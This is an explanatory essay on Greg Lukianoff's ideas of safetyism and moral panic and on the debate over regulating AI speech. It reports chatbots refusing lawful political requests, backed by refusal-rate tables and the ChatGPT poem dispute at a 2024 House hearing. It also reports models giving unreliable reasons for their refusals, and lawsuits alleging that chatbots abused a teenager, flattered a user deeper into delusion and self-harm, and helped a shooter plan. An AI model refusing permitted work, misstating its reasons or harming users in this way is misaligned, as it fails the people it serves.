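# Greg Lukianoff on safetyism, moral panic and the fear of AI speech

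## The ideas Lukianoff brings to AI: safetyism, moral panic and free speech

Greg Lukianoff is an American constitutional lawyer who heads the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group that litigates and lobbies nationwide. He opposes most regulation of what artificial intelligence systems may say. Opponents of such regulation often describe the fears behind it as "safetyism", a word from Lukianoff's earlier work on universities, or as a "moral panic", a term from 1970s sociology. Lukianoff is only partly responsible for applying these ideas to AI. He has spoken of a "regulatory panic", but the phrase "Preemptive Safetyism" comes from the free speech historian Jacob Mchangama, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wrote of a moral panic about AI.

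Before joining FIRE in 2001, Lukianoff worked for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California and other groups, according to Porchlight Books' *Greg Lukianoff*. The E in FIRE then stood for Education, and the group defended students and professors whom universities had punished for speech. It now also works in courts, in legislatures and online. FIRE's *Greg Lukianoff* lists his books, from *Unlearning Liberty* (2012), on campus censorship, to *The War on Words* (2025), written with Nadine Strossen, a former ACLU president. He testified to Congress about AI in 2024.

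### From a campus essay to safetyism

*The Coddling of the American Mind*, an essay in *The Atlantic* by Lukianoff and the New York University social psychologist Jonathan Haidt (2015), described a student movement to clear campuses of words and ideas that might cause discomfort. They distinguished it from the political correctness of the 1980s and 1990s, which had tried to restrict hate speech and widen the literary canon. They thought the newer movement was mostly about emotional well-being and that it punished people who got in its way, even by accident. They called this impulse "vindictive protectiveness".

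In one of their cases, an Asian American student association at Brandeis University put up an installation on the steps of an academic hall with examples of microaggressions (small, often unintended slights), such as "Aren't you supposed to be good at math?" Other Asian American students felt that the display was itself a microaggression. The association took it down, and its president emailed the whole student body to apologise for any hurt the display had caused.

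Lukianoff and Haidt added a psychological mechanism to existing complaints about campus sensitivity. They took it from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches patients to notice distorted habits of thought, such as catastrophising or treating a feeling as proof of a fact, and to check each thought against the evidence. They argued that campus rules were teaching students the distortions instead. Since 2013, they wrote, universities had defined harassment as speech that is merely "unwelcome", so that a student's feeling became evidence of an offence.

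They made a similar argument about trigger warnings, which are notices that a text or lecture may upset people who have lived through trauma. Someone who panics in a stuck elevator may develop a phobia, and will keep it as long as friends help her avoid elevators. A therapist would have her look at an elevator from across a lobby, then press the button, then ride up one floor, until the fear fades. On this view, shielding students from upsetting material would preserve their fear. It could also spread the fear to students who never had it, because people learn what is dangerous partly by watching others.

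The 2018 book of the same title turned this into a general account. Lukianoff and Haidt blamed three "Great Untruths", which Stanford Law School's *In Print* reproduces. They are the ideas that hardship leaves people weaker (the Untruth of Fragility), that people should always trust what they feel (the Untruth of Emotional Reasoning) and that life is a fight between the good and the evil (the Untruth of Us Versus Them). To count as a Great Untruth, an idea must contradict both ancient wisdom and modern psychology, and must harm those who adopt it.

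Lukianoff and Haidt base their case against the Untruth of Fragility on antifragility, the essayist Nassim Taleb's term for things that grow stronger under stress. A china cup is fragile, and a plastic cup merely survives being dropped. Muscles and immune systems are antifragile because they weaken without strain. Lukianoff and Haidt argue that young people are antifragile too. If they are right, protection does harm that the protector does not see, because each hard experience an adult removes is practice the child loses. In a passage quoted in NYU Stern's *Insights on the meaning of safety from Professor Jonathan Haidt's book*, they warn against letting the meaning of "safety" expand until it "equates emotional discomfort with physical danger".

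Haidt and Lukianoff call the resulting outlook safetyism, which they define as a culture or set of beliefs that treats safety as "a sacred value". People who hold it stop trading safety off against anything else, however small or unlikely the danger. The same passage begins by granting that "Safety is good, of course", so the word does not cover caution in general. Someone who weighs the size and likelihood of a harm against what would be given up to prevent it is being careful, even if the precaution turns out to be strict. The word applies when people stop weighing these things, or when they count being upset as "harm".

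### The evidence on the diagnosis

The thesis combines three claims that could each be true or false independently: that safetyist beliefs are associated with distorted thinking, that protective practices either do not help students or harm them, and that the culture has helped raise rates of anxiety and depression.

Some evidence links safetyism with distorted thinking. *Cognitive distortions linked to safetyism beliefs, support for trigger warnings* (Sanchez, 2022), an article on the news site PsyPost, describes a survey by Jared Celniker and colleagues of 786 people from a participant pool at the University of California, Irvine. Participants said how often they engaged in ten common distortions and how far they agreed with statements such as that speech can be violence. Those who reported more distortions held stronger safetyist beliefs, and the association remained after controlling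 for resilience and analytic thinking. P2P Foundation's *Trigger Warnings* reproduces notes in which Lukianoff and Jonathan Haidt call the result "consistent with our claim that the Great Untruths are harmful". It is, but it is equally consistent with anxious people wanting more protection, and Celniker's team warned that distortions might go with extreme beliefs of any kind. The team had also created its measure of safetyism for this one study.

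*The words can harm scale* (2026), a larger survey by Pratt, Jones and colleagues, asked 956 American adults, chosen to mirror the population, ten questions about whether speech can do lasting psychological damage. People who believed this more strongly were more anxious and depressed, as Lukianoff and Haidt would predict. They were also more inclined to support top-down censorship, with a correlation of 0.52, the strongest political link in the data. But the correlation with age was only −0.10, so age accounts for about one per cent of the variation in scores. This fits poorly with the idea of a coddled generation, although one survey cannot show whether older people have changed their minds too. Black participants scored about 11 points higher than white ones on a 100-point scale. Pratt and colleagues had suggested beforehand that groups who meet more hostile speech might believe more strongly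 in its harm because of that experience. If so, their belief would not be a result of distorted thinking.

The best evidence on protective practices concerns trigger warnings. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) pooled twelve studies with over 7,000 participants, and nearly every comparison included trauma survivors. A summary of the 2022 preprint, published under the same title by the Australian mental health site Life in Mind, gives the effect sizes in standard deviations. Warnings changed people's distress at the material itself by 0.02, which is effectively zero. They raised anxiety beforehand by 0.43, a moderate effect, though the confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 0.77. Their effect on avoidance was 0.06, with an interval that includes zero.

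These numbers weaken the claim by advocates of warnings that a warned reader could prepare or stay away. They also weaken part of the case that Lukianoff and Haidt made in 2015. The elevator argument depends on the idea that a fear persists when people avoid what they fear. If warned readers read the text anyway, as most did, the warning has not prevented their exposure, and the remaining harm is a spell of unease before they start. Warnings could still do slow damage over years. The British Psychological Society's *Do trigger warnings work as intended?* (2023) notes that most of the studies measured people at a single point in time. In Heterodox Academy's *The Illusion of 'Following the Science' in the War Over Trigger Warnings*, the meta-analysts told opponents of warnings that the result "does not mean you're right about anything else in particular".

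The evidence is somewhat more favorable to safe spaces, another of the essay's targets. In *Sending Signals*, Pratt, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 738 American undergraduates to watch an instructor open a short lecture on trauma with a trigger warning, a safe space notice, both or neither. Pratt told PsyPost that the safe space notices "made students more open to discussing difficult topics", nearly the opposite of what one would expect from the coddling thesis. The notices also made the instructor seem more left-wing and more authoritarian. Jones and Bellet worked on this experiment, the questionnaire and the meta-analysis, so the three results are less independent than they look.

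The claim about a generation's mental health is the weakest of these claims. Lukianoff and Haidt cited surveys in which the share of students who had felt overwhelming anxiety in the past year rose from 49 to 54 per cent in five years, and added that they did "not mean to imply simple causation". The book attributes the problem to six causes, including political polarisation, fearful parenting and the decline of unsupervised play. Haidt has since put much more emphasis on phones and social media, and supports limits on children's use of them.

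Critics also disputed whether students had changed at all. The political scientist Jeffrey Sachs, drawing on a long-running national poll called the General Social Survey, argued in the *Washington Post* in 2018 that young Americans were, if anything, more willing than their elders to let controversial speakers talk. Haidt and the psychologist Sean Stevens replied that such data mostly captured Millennials, whereas the change began with the students who reached campus from about 2013. Moira Weigel, who reviewed the book for the *Guardian*, objected that Lukianoff and Haidt treat political grievances as faults in the thinking of the people who hold them. Lukianoff and Haidt did concede in their 2015 essay that racist and sexist remarks happen on campus and that students are right to raise them. Still, Weigel identified a real gap in their argument. A CBT patient has to check a fear against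 the facts before calling it distorted, and sometimes the facts support the fear.

### What makes an alarm a moral panic

The sociology of moral panic has the same difficulty. Stanley Cohen gave the term its standard meaning in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of the British reaction to the Mods and the Rockers, two youth groups who scuffled and broke some windows in the seaside town of Clacton over Easter 1964. Newspapers reported this as though gangs had sacked the town, and police, magistrates and politicians responded to the coverage. Cohen described a pattern in which a condition or group comes to stand for a threat to society's values, the media present it in stereotyped form, and authorities and experts compete to offer remedies. The alarm may then fade or lead to new laws.

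Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda turned the idea into a checklist in *Moral Panics* (1994). They looked for heightened concern about some behaviour, hostility towards the people blamed for it, wide agreement that the threat is real, a reaction out of proportion to the harm, and alarm that flares up and dies down quickly (volatility). Disproportion separates a panic from a justified alarm, which can have most of these features too. For example, people had good reason to be concerned about drunk driving, to be hostile towards drunk drivers and to largely agree that the threat was real.

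Goode and Ben-Yehuda proposed signs that a fear is out of proportion to the danger. Campaigners may exaggerate or invent figures, the public may ignore other dangers that are just as bad, or attention may surge while the problem stays the same size. Lukianoff and Haidt's account of protective parenting includes a good example, the fear of kidnapping that put missing children's faces on American milk cartons in 1984. Campaigners of that period spoke of as many as 50,000 abductions by strangers a year. A Justice Department study later estimated that in 1999 there were about 115 kidnappings of the kind people feared.

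That comparison works because kidnappings could be counted. The sociologist P. A. J. Waddington objected in 1986 that researchers studying moral panics often had no such measure and used the term for any alarm they did not share. His objection is strongest when the feared harm lies in the future, because past figures can show only that it has not happened yet. A fair test then needs a forecast specific enough to be proved wrong, stating what kind of harm will occur, how much, and by what date.

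Moral panic and safetyism are different mistakes, although writers often confuse them. In a moral panic, people misjudge the size of a threat. Safetyism is a mistake in how people weigh safety against other goals, and they can make it even when they estimate the risk accurately. Lukianoff and Haidt come closest to the sociology of panic in the book's chapter on witch hunts, which draws on Albert Bergesen's work on political purges. The signs they list are sudden onset, charges of crimes against the group, and trivial or invented offences. They add that bystanders are afraid to defend the accused.

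### False speech in American law

Lukianoff accepts that words can hurt. In FIRE's *Ten arguments against free speech*, a podcast about *The War on Words*, he calls it "idiotic" to read free speech as a claim that words are harmless, and gives "I don't love you anymore" as an example of a sentence that can devastate. He argues that a punch causes pain directly, while words hurt through the listener's interpretation, which people can train. Strossen makes the legal version of the argument. American courts once let governments punish speech that merely tended towards some bad result, but in most cases they now ask whether it directly causes or imminently threatens serious harm. She traces this standard to Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1927 that "Only an emergency can justify repression."

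The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, and it has no general exception for falsehood. In FIRE's *Censorship won't cure disinformation*, Strossen explains that the government may punish a false statement when it "directly, immediately causes specific serious harm". Fraud, perjury and defamation (a falsehood that damages someone's reputation) meet that test. "Misinformation" and "disinformation" have no specific legal meaning. Strossen says people use them for false or misleading speech that the government cannot punish because its possible harms are indirect and speculative.

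Even defamation law is limited when the target holds power. Before 1964, Southern officials tried to silence civil rights activists and national newspapers by suing them over trivial factual errors. The Supreme Court stopped this in *New York Times v. Sullivan*, which requires public officials suing for defamation to prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Strossen and Mchangama both conclude that whoever can punish falsehood will tend to use that power against critics. Mchangama's American example is the Sedition Act of 1798, which the governing Federalists used to prosecute their opponents for "false, scandalous, or malicious writings".

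*United States v. Alvarez* (2012) settled the matter for plain lies. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a local California water board, had falsely claimed at a public meeting to hold the Medal of Honor, and a federal statute made that a crime. The Court struck the statute down six to three. Four of the six refused to recognise any general exception for false statements. The other two applied a milder test and thought a narrower law might survive. Congress passed one in 2013 that punishes such a lie only when the liar means to get money, property or some other tangible benefit.

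## Harmful outputs: the case against shielding users from what AI says

Lukianoff has made his case about AI outputs in pieces, in testimony to Congress and in essays. Put together, it has four steps:

1. People gain knowledge by meeting ideas that are wrong or offensive and testing them.
2. Shielding people from such ideas slows the growth of knowledge and leaves the people themselves weaker.
3. Chatbots shield people in this way when they refuse lawful requests, whether a company or a government wrote the rule behind the refusal.
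4. Refusals therefore do harm, and they do the most harm when the state requires them.

Lukianoff states nearly all of this himself. He told Congress in 2024 that knowledge comes from a "necessarily decentralized process of testing and retesting", and that people should therefore see value in speech even when it looks wrongheaded or useless. He objected to AI programs that refuse questions on prohibited topics, and called regulatory overreach the most chilling threat that government poses in this area. The exception is the claim that refusals weaken the user, which is an inference from *The Coddling of the American Mind*. That book is about children and students, and adults who use chatbots may not resemble them.

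Refusals fit the book's argument better than trigger warnings do in one respect. Most students who get a warning read the text anyway, but a user who gets a refusal receives nothing, at least from that chatbot. How much users lose depends on what chatbots refuse.

### The House hearing of February 2024

Lukianoff testified on 6 February 2024 before a Republican-led House subcommittee (House Judiciary Committee, *Hearing on the Weaponization of the Federal Government*, 2024). The Republicans mainly wanted to discuss federal grants for AI tools that detect misinformation, while the Democrats focused mainly on Donald Trump. Lukianoff, who said he is on the left, compared AI to the printing press, which he said disrupted Europe at first but then did more for art, science and knowledge than any other invention. He warned that a "regulatory panic" could let a few people decide for everyone which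 questions AI may answer, and that heavy regulation would favour companies already in the market. Without competing models, he said, society might end up with "a massive body of purported official facts that we can't actually trust".

Lukianoff drew much of his evidence from universities. He said their hate speech rules had led them to punish people merely for reading about racism, and he worried that President Biden's executive order on AI took the regulation of hate speech for granted. He thought it unscientific to expect an AI system to detect microaggressions and impose one set of manners on everybody. He also pointed out that most people who program AI graduated from elite colleges, and asked the members to imagine everyone living on the most repressive campus in the country.

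FIRE surveys students about which speakers a college should allow on campus. When it put the same questions to ChatGPT, the chatbot called one of them inappropriate. "It treats us like children, not citizens", Lukianoff said. He made the same complaint about the White House. In January 2021 it had asked Twitter to remove a post by Robert F. Kennedy Jr. that linked the death of the baseball player Hank Aaron to a Covid vaccine. Lukianoff said he could read the post and make up his own mind. He is objecting to being patronised, and that objection would stand even if refusals did not make people weaker.

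FIRE had also asked ChatGPT for a poem on why each member of the subcommittee was the best politician in the country, starting with its chair, Jim Jordan. Lukianoff reported that ChatGPT wrote a poem for every Democrat, refused for Jordan and Dan Bishop, and wrote only generic ones for Matt Gaetz and Harriet Hageman. He called the example comical but said that political bias in AI was among the things that scared him most, because people would rely on the technology for so many decisions.

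Stacey Plaskett, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, then produced a poem praising Jordan that her staff had obtained from ChatGPT. She offered to read it aloud, but Jordan preferred to put it in the record. When Bishop asked Lukianoff to explain the test again, Lukianoff predicted that critics would try to refute it by saying they got a different result, and said that FIRE had screenshots. He agreed that the answers varied between attempts ("No kidding, it's inconsistent") but said they consistently favoured one side. Plaskett later entered more poems, all from ChatGPT 3.5. By the end, the record listed poems praising eleven of the twelve Republicans, including Bishop, Gaetz and Hageman, and one praising Plaskett.

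Lukianoff and Plaskett could both have been reporting accurately. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same request can fail once and succeed a minute later. The screenshots would show that ChatGPT sometimes refused to praise Republicans, and Plaskett's poems show that it did not always refuse. Establishing a consistent lean would require sending each request many times and comparing the refusal rates for the two parties. Neither offered such a count in these exchanges.

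### AI as a hidden censor

In 2024 Lukianoff mostly feared what governments would do to AI, but by May 2025 he was also worried about its effects on users. In Reason's *Will AI Kill Our Freedom To Think?* (2025), he and Brendan McCord, founder of the nonprofit Cosmos Institute, describe two possible futures. In the first, AI becomes a "shadow censor". Hidden ranking rules hold back dissent, fear of lawsuits chills speech, and default recommendations and flattering prompts dull people's judgment until they stop questioning what they read. In the second, AI raises counterarguments and encourages people to check the evidence.

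Lukianoff and McCord's main example is a child with asthma who might improve on a drug prescribed off-label, for a use that regulators have not approved. If an AI search shows only approved treatments, the parents may never learn that this one exists, although nobody has banned it. A company might want such a filter because it would also hide useless or dangerous treatments. They reply with three principles from the philosopher John Stuart Mill, which they call "Mill's Trident": people make mistakes, ideas improve when others oppose them, and even true beliefs lose their force unless people keep re-examining them.

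They want AI companies to be more open about their systems, and users to be able to compare and switch between competing models. FIRE and the Cosmos Institute announced $1 million in grants for open-source AI projects with these aims. Their suggestions include an AI system that attacks the user's assumptions, an arena where models debate before a live audience, and a tamper-proof public log of every answer a model gives.

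The worry about flattery complicates the case against refusals. A chatbot that agreed with everything would pass any test for refusals but still weaken its users' judgment. By the logic of antifragility, it might be worse than one that often refuses, because a user who is refused at least knows that something is missing.

### What chatbots refuse

Jacob Mchangama, who runs the think tank The Future of Free Speech and is a senior fellow at FIRE, has tried to measure AI refusals. In FIRE's *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators*, he contrasts two approaches to AI. Under "User Empowerment", AI is a neutral tool, and the law should punish people who use it for fraud or harassment but leave controversial subjects alone. Under "Preemptive Safetyism", some speech is inherently harmful and should be blocked before anyone creates it.

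Mchangama admits that the public leans towards restriction. In all 33 countries his think tank surveyed, fewer than half of respondents supported letting AI generate content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag. Americans were more divided in a FIRE poll from May 2025. About 47 per cent prioritised free speech in politics, even if that meant allowing some deceptive content, while 41 per cent prioritised protection from misinformation. But 69 per cent were at least moderately concerned that the government might use AI rules to silence criticism of elected officials.

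His label uses the word "safetyism" too broadly, because a company that blocks some content in advance may still have weighed the drawbacks. Mchangama does not object to every such block. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) describe safeguards as "both natural and necessary", because people may use chatbots to incite violence, produce child sexual abuse material or commit other crimes. They ask for clear and proportionate rules.

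In early 2024 Mchangama's think tank tested six chatbots with 268 prompts on lawful but controversial subjects, such as transgender athletes in women's sports and the theory that Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory. The chatbots refused more than 40 per cent. They would also often argue one side of a question but not the other, according to a passage from the think tank's report in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, though the evidence was anecdotal. When the think tank repeated the tests in 2025, the refusal rate was about 25 per cent.

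Calvet-Bademunt and his co-authors ran another test in August and September 2025, sending 64 prompts to each of eight models. Of these, 24 asked for the arguments in favour of a view and 40 asked for a Facebook post promoting one. The table shows the percentage of prompts each model accepted, with the 2024 result for the same company where there is one.

| Model (company) | Arguments | Facebook posts | All prompts | 2024 |
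|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100 | 93 | 95 | – |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 (Mistral AI) | 100 | 93 | 95 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100 | 85 | 91 | 46 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100 | 68 | 80 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 79 | 80 | 80 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100 | 58 | 73 | 36 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 75 | 40 | 53 | – |

In this small test, the models refused about 17 per cent of the prompts on average. The researchers sent each prompt once, in English, and agreed on the topics among themselves. They also used more prompts than in 2024, so the comparison between years is rough. They took the improvement as a sign that companies can loosen their rules "without compromising safety", but they measured only refusals.

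The first column counts against the claim that refusals keep people from ideas. All six American and French models supplied every argument the researchers asked for. The only requests they refused were for advocacy, so users could still learn what the other side thinks. Those refusals may be a real loss for someone who wants help with political writing, but they have little to do with antifragility. The two Chinese models did withhold arguments, always on subjects sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre, the treatment of the Uyghurs and the status of Taiwan. China's government requires controls of this kind, so these results support Lukianoff's view that refusals do most harm when the state is behind them.

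The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) suggests that such governments' influence may reach further. The Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models from American and Chinese companies for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders around the world. The models refused 14 per cent of these requests for countries that permit such criticism and 34 per cent for countries that restrict it. The researchers sent the requests from Australia, where the restrictive countries' laws do not apply. Gemini 3 Pro still cited Thailand's lèse-majesté laws, which make it a crime to insult the monarchy, when it refused to write a flyer against the Thai king. Claude Opus 4 once explained that protest material could put people at risk or be "inflammatory".

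This is better evidence for Lukianoff's fears than the poems about congressmen, because the Board compared rates and the models were refusing to criticise rulers. The Board could not establish the cause, which might be the training data, deliberate rules or both. It also warned that the reasons a model gives for refusing are not reliable. Some models cited a policy against criticising named leaders when the leader was Xi Jinping, then criticised Donald Trump on request. The same caution applies to the chatbot response that called FIRE's survey question inappropriate.

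### Minors and users in crisis

The case against shielding users assumes they are adults who can hear a bad idea and reject it, but several lawsuits concern people who were unable to do so.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot platform Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had talked for months with chatbots, including one modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* reports that Garcia alleged the chatbots were sexually exploitative and abusive and had made him anxious and depressed. At the end of his last conversation, he asked what the chatbot would say if he could come home right now, and it replied, "Please do my sweet king," according to TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), which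 defends free speech protection for chatbots.

Out of context, that reply is harmless, and a rule against particular kinds of content might not have caught it. It does not express an offensive idea that a more resilient reader would have learned to rebut. Garcia's complaint was about how a product had behaved towards a child over a long period, which a defence of exposure to disagreeable ideas does not address.

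Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that listeners have a right to receive speech whatever its source. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed and said she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output is speech. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* describes this as declining to decide the question. FIRE still thought the ruling dangerous. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) urged an immediate appeal and called the judge's approach "unduly narrow and dismissive". FIRE fears that officials could dictate what chatbots say if their output is not speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued similarly that the government might then ban chatbots that criticise it. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer who founded the Social Media Victims Law Center,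 told Bloomberg Government that a chatbot's output is not meant to communicate a person's thoughts. The parties settled, and in July 2026 Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI Have Speech Rights?* found that courts had still given no definitive guidance.

A court could accept FIRE's view that AI output is speech and still hold a company liable for some of it, as courts do with fraud and defamation. A family that could prove a chatbot directly caused a death would have an argument even under the standard Strossen defends, though proving it would be hard. Age limits are another possible response, but FIRE is wary of them. Lukianoff told the House subcommittee that FIRE was challenging a Utah law requiring social media companies to verify every user's age.

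Tech Justice Law, a group whose founder helped bring the Character.AI case, filed three suits against OpenAI in October 2026, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Adults are suing too. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports that a man with bipolar disorder claims ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. If his allegations are true, ChatGPT harmed him by agreeing with him, which is close to what Lukianoff and McCord feared from flattering prompts. A chatbot that contradicted a delusion would expose the user to an unwelcome idea. The exposure therapy in *Coddling* doesn't support leaving such a user alone with the chatbot either, because in therapy a trained person decides how much the patient can take.

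Other suits are about harm to third parties. A widow whose husband died in the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it, a claim that does not depend on whether users grow stronger by reading difficult material. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, saying it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow replies that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports.

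### Why a refusal is not a First Amendment violation

If ChatGPT refused to write a poem about Jim Jordan, OpenAI did not violate anyone's constitutional rights. Lukianoff and McCord acknowledge that constitutional protections for speech "were built to check governments", not private AI systems. FIRE's legal position goes further. *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech* compares the engineers who build a chatbot, and the users who prompt it, to writers, directors and journalists. On that view, a company's choice of what its chatbot will not write is also protected expression, and a law forcing ChatGPT to praise Jordan would raise a First Amendment problem. Lukianoff's complaint about refusals is therefore cultural. He thinks companies use their freedom badly, and he can try to persuade them, or fund competitors, without going to court.

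FIRE kept to this distinction when a state official complained much as Lukianoff had. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then attorney general of Missouri, accused ChatGPT of partisan bias because it had ranked Trump lowest among recent presidents on antisemitism, and threatened to investigate OpenAI for misleading consumers. FIRE took OpenAI's side. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* (2025) explains the legal difference using *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), in which the National Rifle Association accused a New York regulator of pressing insurers to stop doing business with the group because of its views. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the NRA. Officials may criticise a company's choices but may not use their legal powers to coerce it into suppressing speech.

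The distinction is harder to apply when a company quietly gives in to a government. Mchangama gives the example of Google, which for much of 2024 restricted what Gemini would say about Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, after India's government accused the company of breaking the law. A user who is refused an answer cannot tell whether the company or a government prompted the refusal. FIRE has proposed a federal law, the SMART Act, that would require officials to disclose their communications with chatbot companies about moderating content. The Oversight Board wants companies to tell users when a law or government pressure has shaped an answer, and to name the country responsible.

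## AI disinformation and the comparison with earlier media panics

Many American proposals to regulate AI speech rest on the fear that people will use AI to spread falsehoods, especially before elections. Free speech advocates argue from history that every new medium has made people afraid of falsehood, that attempts to suppress falsehoods failed or did more harm than the falsehoods did, and that AI is one more new medium. They conclude that lawmakers should discount the fear and rely on existing laws against fraud and defamation.

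Lukianoff has argued for only part of this comparison. In his written statement to Congress, *Greg Lukianoff testimony before the House Judiciary Committee, February 6, 2024*, he listed the printing press, the telegraph, radio, phones and the internet, and credited each with speeding up the growth of knowledge. He put AI last and predicted that attempts to "put the genie back in the bottle" would fail. He did not say that each medium had caused a panic about falsehood. That premise comes from Mchangama, who in January 2024 described warnings about AI-powered lies as an "elite panic", a reaction he thinks recurs whenever new technology gives the public information that gatekeepers have not filtered.

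Mchangama also supplies most of the evidence about suppression, in his answer on disinformation for Lukianoff and Strossen's series on FIRE's website. FIRE published it in 2022, before ChatGPT, and Lukianoff wrote only the introduction. Mchangama cites an English law of 1275 that punished false tales about the king and "the Great Men of the Realm". Henry VIII banned publications containing "open and manifest errors and slanders" against his authority. Lenin's government began with a decree against newspapers that distorted the facts, promised it was temporary, then made the controls permanent. In 2021, 47 journalists were in prison on false-news charges in countries such as Egypt and Myanmar.

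These examples show that rulers use laws against falsehood to protect themselves. They do not show that suppression fails, because in Lenin's Russia it worked well for the people who ordered it. They also do not show that falsehoods are harmless. Mchangama himself calls disinformation "a serious problem worthy of debate and countermeasures", and Strossen recommends answering it with accurate information, ideally before people see the false version. Their history is a good argument against giving governments the power to punish falsehood, but a weaker one for the claim that people exaggerate the danger.

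### Online indecency and violent video games

Two American cases fit the idea of a panic better. *California and other states are rushing to regulate AI* (2024), a Los Angeles Times opinion article that FIRE republished, uses the Communications Decency Act of 1996 as its precedent. The Act made it a crime to send "indecent" material to minors online, or to display "patently offensive" material where minors could see it. While Congress was considering the bill, *Time* ran a cover story on "cyberporn", and Senator Charles Grassley told colleagues that 83.5 per cent of the images in a study of the internet were pornographic. The figure came from an undergraduate's research and described images in certain discussion groups. Critics calculated from the same research that pornographic images made up less than half a per cent of internet traffic.

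Goode and Ben-Yehuda list inflated figures like this one among the signs of a panic. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down the indecency rules because they would also have kept lawful material from adults. Concern about children continued after the ruling, and in 2025 the Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check visitors' ages.

The video game case concerned a 2005 California law that banned the sale or rental of violent games to minors. The Supreme Court struck it down seven to two in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion described earlier scares over dime novels, films, radio dramas, comic books, television and song lyrics. Scalia also examined the studies California relied on, which found correlations between violent games and small changes in aggression, such as players subjecting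 another person to louder noises minutes after a game. One of the state's experts had found effects of about the same size from cartoons.

Later research has mostly supported Scalia. Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein (2019) fixed their analysis in advance, studied about 1,000 British teenagers, and found no link between violent games and aggression as rated by parents or carers. A 2018 meta-analysis by Anna Prescott and colleagues, of 24 studies and more than 17,000 young people, did find a small link with later physical aggression. Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed that the law should be struck down, still warned the Court against assuming that a new technology is essentially the same as a familiar one.

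In both cases, legislators wanted to keep lawful material from children, and falsehood was not at issue. The cases are therefore closer to the Character.AI lawsuit than to a law on election deepfakes.

In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben explains why such alarms keep coming back. One of her examples is an American paediatrician who concluded in 1941 that more than half of the children he had studied were addicted to radio and film crime dramas. In Orben's account, a new technology worries the public, and politicians ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from nothing because they treat each technology as unlike the last. A newer technology arrives before they have good answers, and attention shifts to it. Her theory is about why evidence comes too late to guide policy. An alarm can fade this way without anyone showing that it was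 false, so the paper gives less support to Lukianoff's allies than its title suggests.

### Deepfakes in Congress and in court

Lukianoff's only exchange about deepfakes at the 2024 hearing lasted a few seconds. According to the House Judiciary Committee's record, Dan Goldman, a New York Democrat, asked whether there is a First Amendment right to distribute deepfakes online. "Of course there is", Lukianoff said. Goldman then asked about distributing them with intent to interfere in an election. Lukianoff replied that if you add "additional steps" it can potentially be criminal. He began another sentence, but Goldman cut him off, saying the answer showed how difficult the issue was. When the chairman later offered him time to respond to Goldman, Lukianoff objected to being dismissed as a partisan and did not return to deepfakes.

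He therefore never said which steps he meant. The *Los Angeles Times* article names defamation, fraud, false light (portraying someone misleadingly) and forgery, and says existing laws "will do just fine". One test of that claim is a case from two weeks before the hearing, when Steve Kramer, a political consultant, sent thousands of New Hampshire voters a phone call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million under existing rules on caller identification, but in 2025 a jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate. Existing law did cover his conduct, but less reliably than the article implies.

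California tried to address AI disinformation with new laws. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a video, labelled as parody, in which an AI version of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom denounced the video and signed two bills that September, and Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

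One bill, AB 2839, prohibited deceptive AI content about candidates within 120 days of an election unless it carried a label. Judge John Mendez blocked it in October 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024). He struck it down in August 2025. Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in election integrity, but held that the state could have protected it while restricting speech less, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They 'Kill the Joke'* (2025). He thought fact-checking and counterspeech should have come first. He also found the law too vague, since California could not say whether Kohls's video broke it.

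The other bill, AB 2655, would have made large platforms remove or label election deepfakes. Mendez struck it down too, but under federal rules for online platforms. He declined to rule on the free speech arguments, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*.

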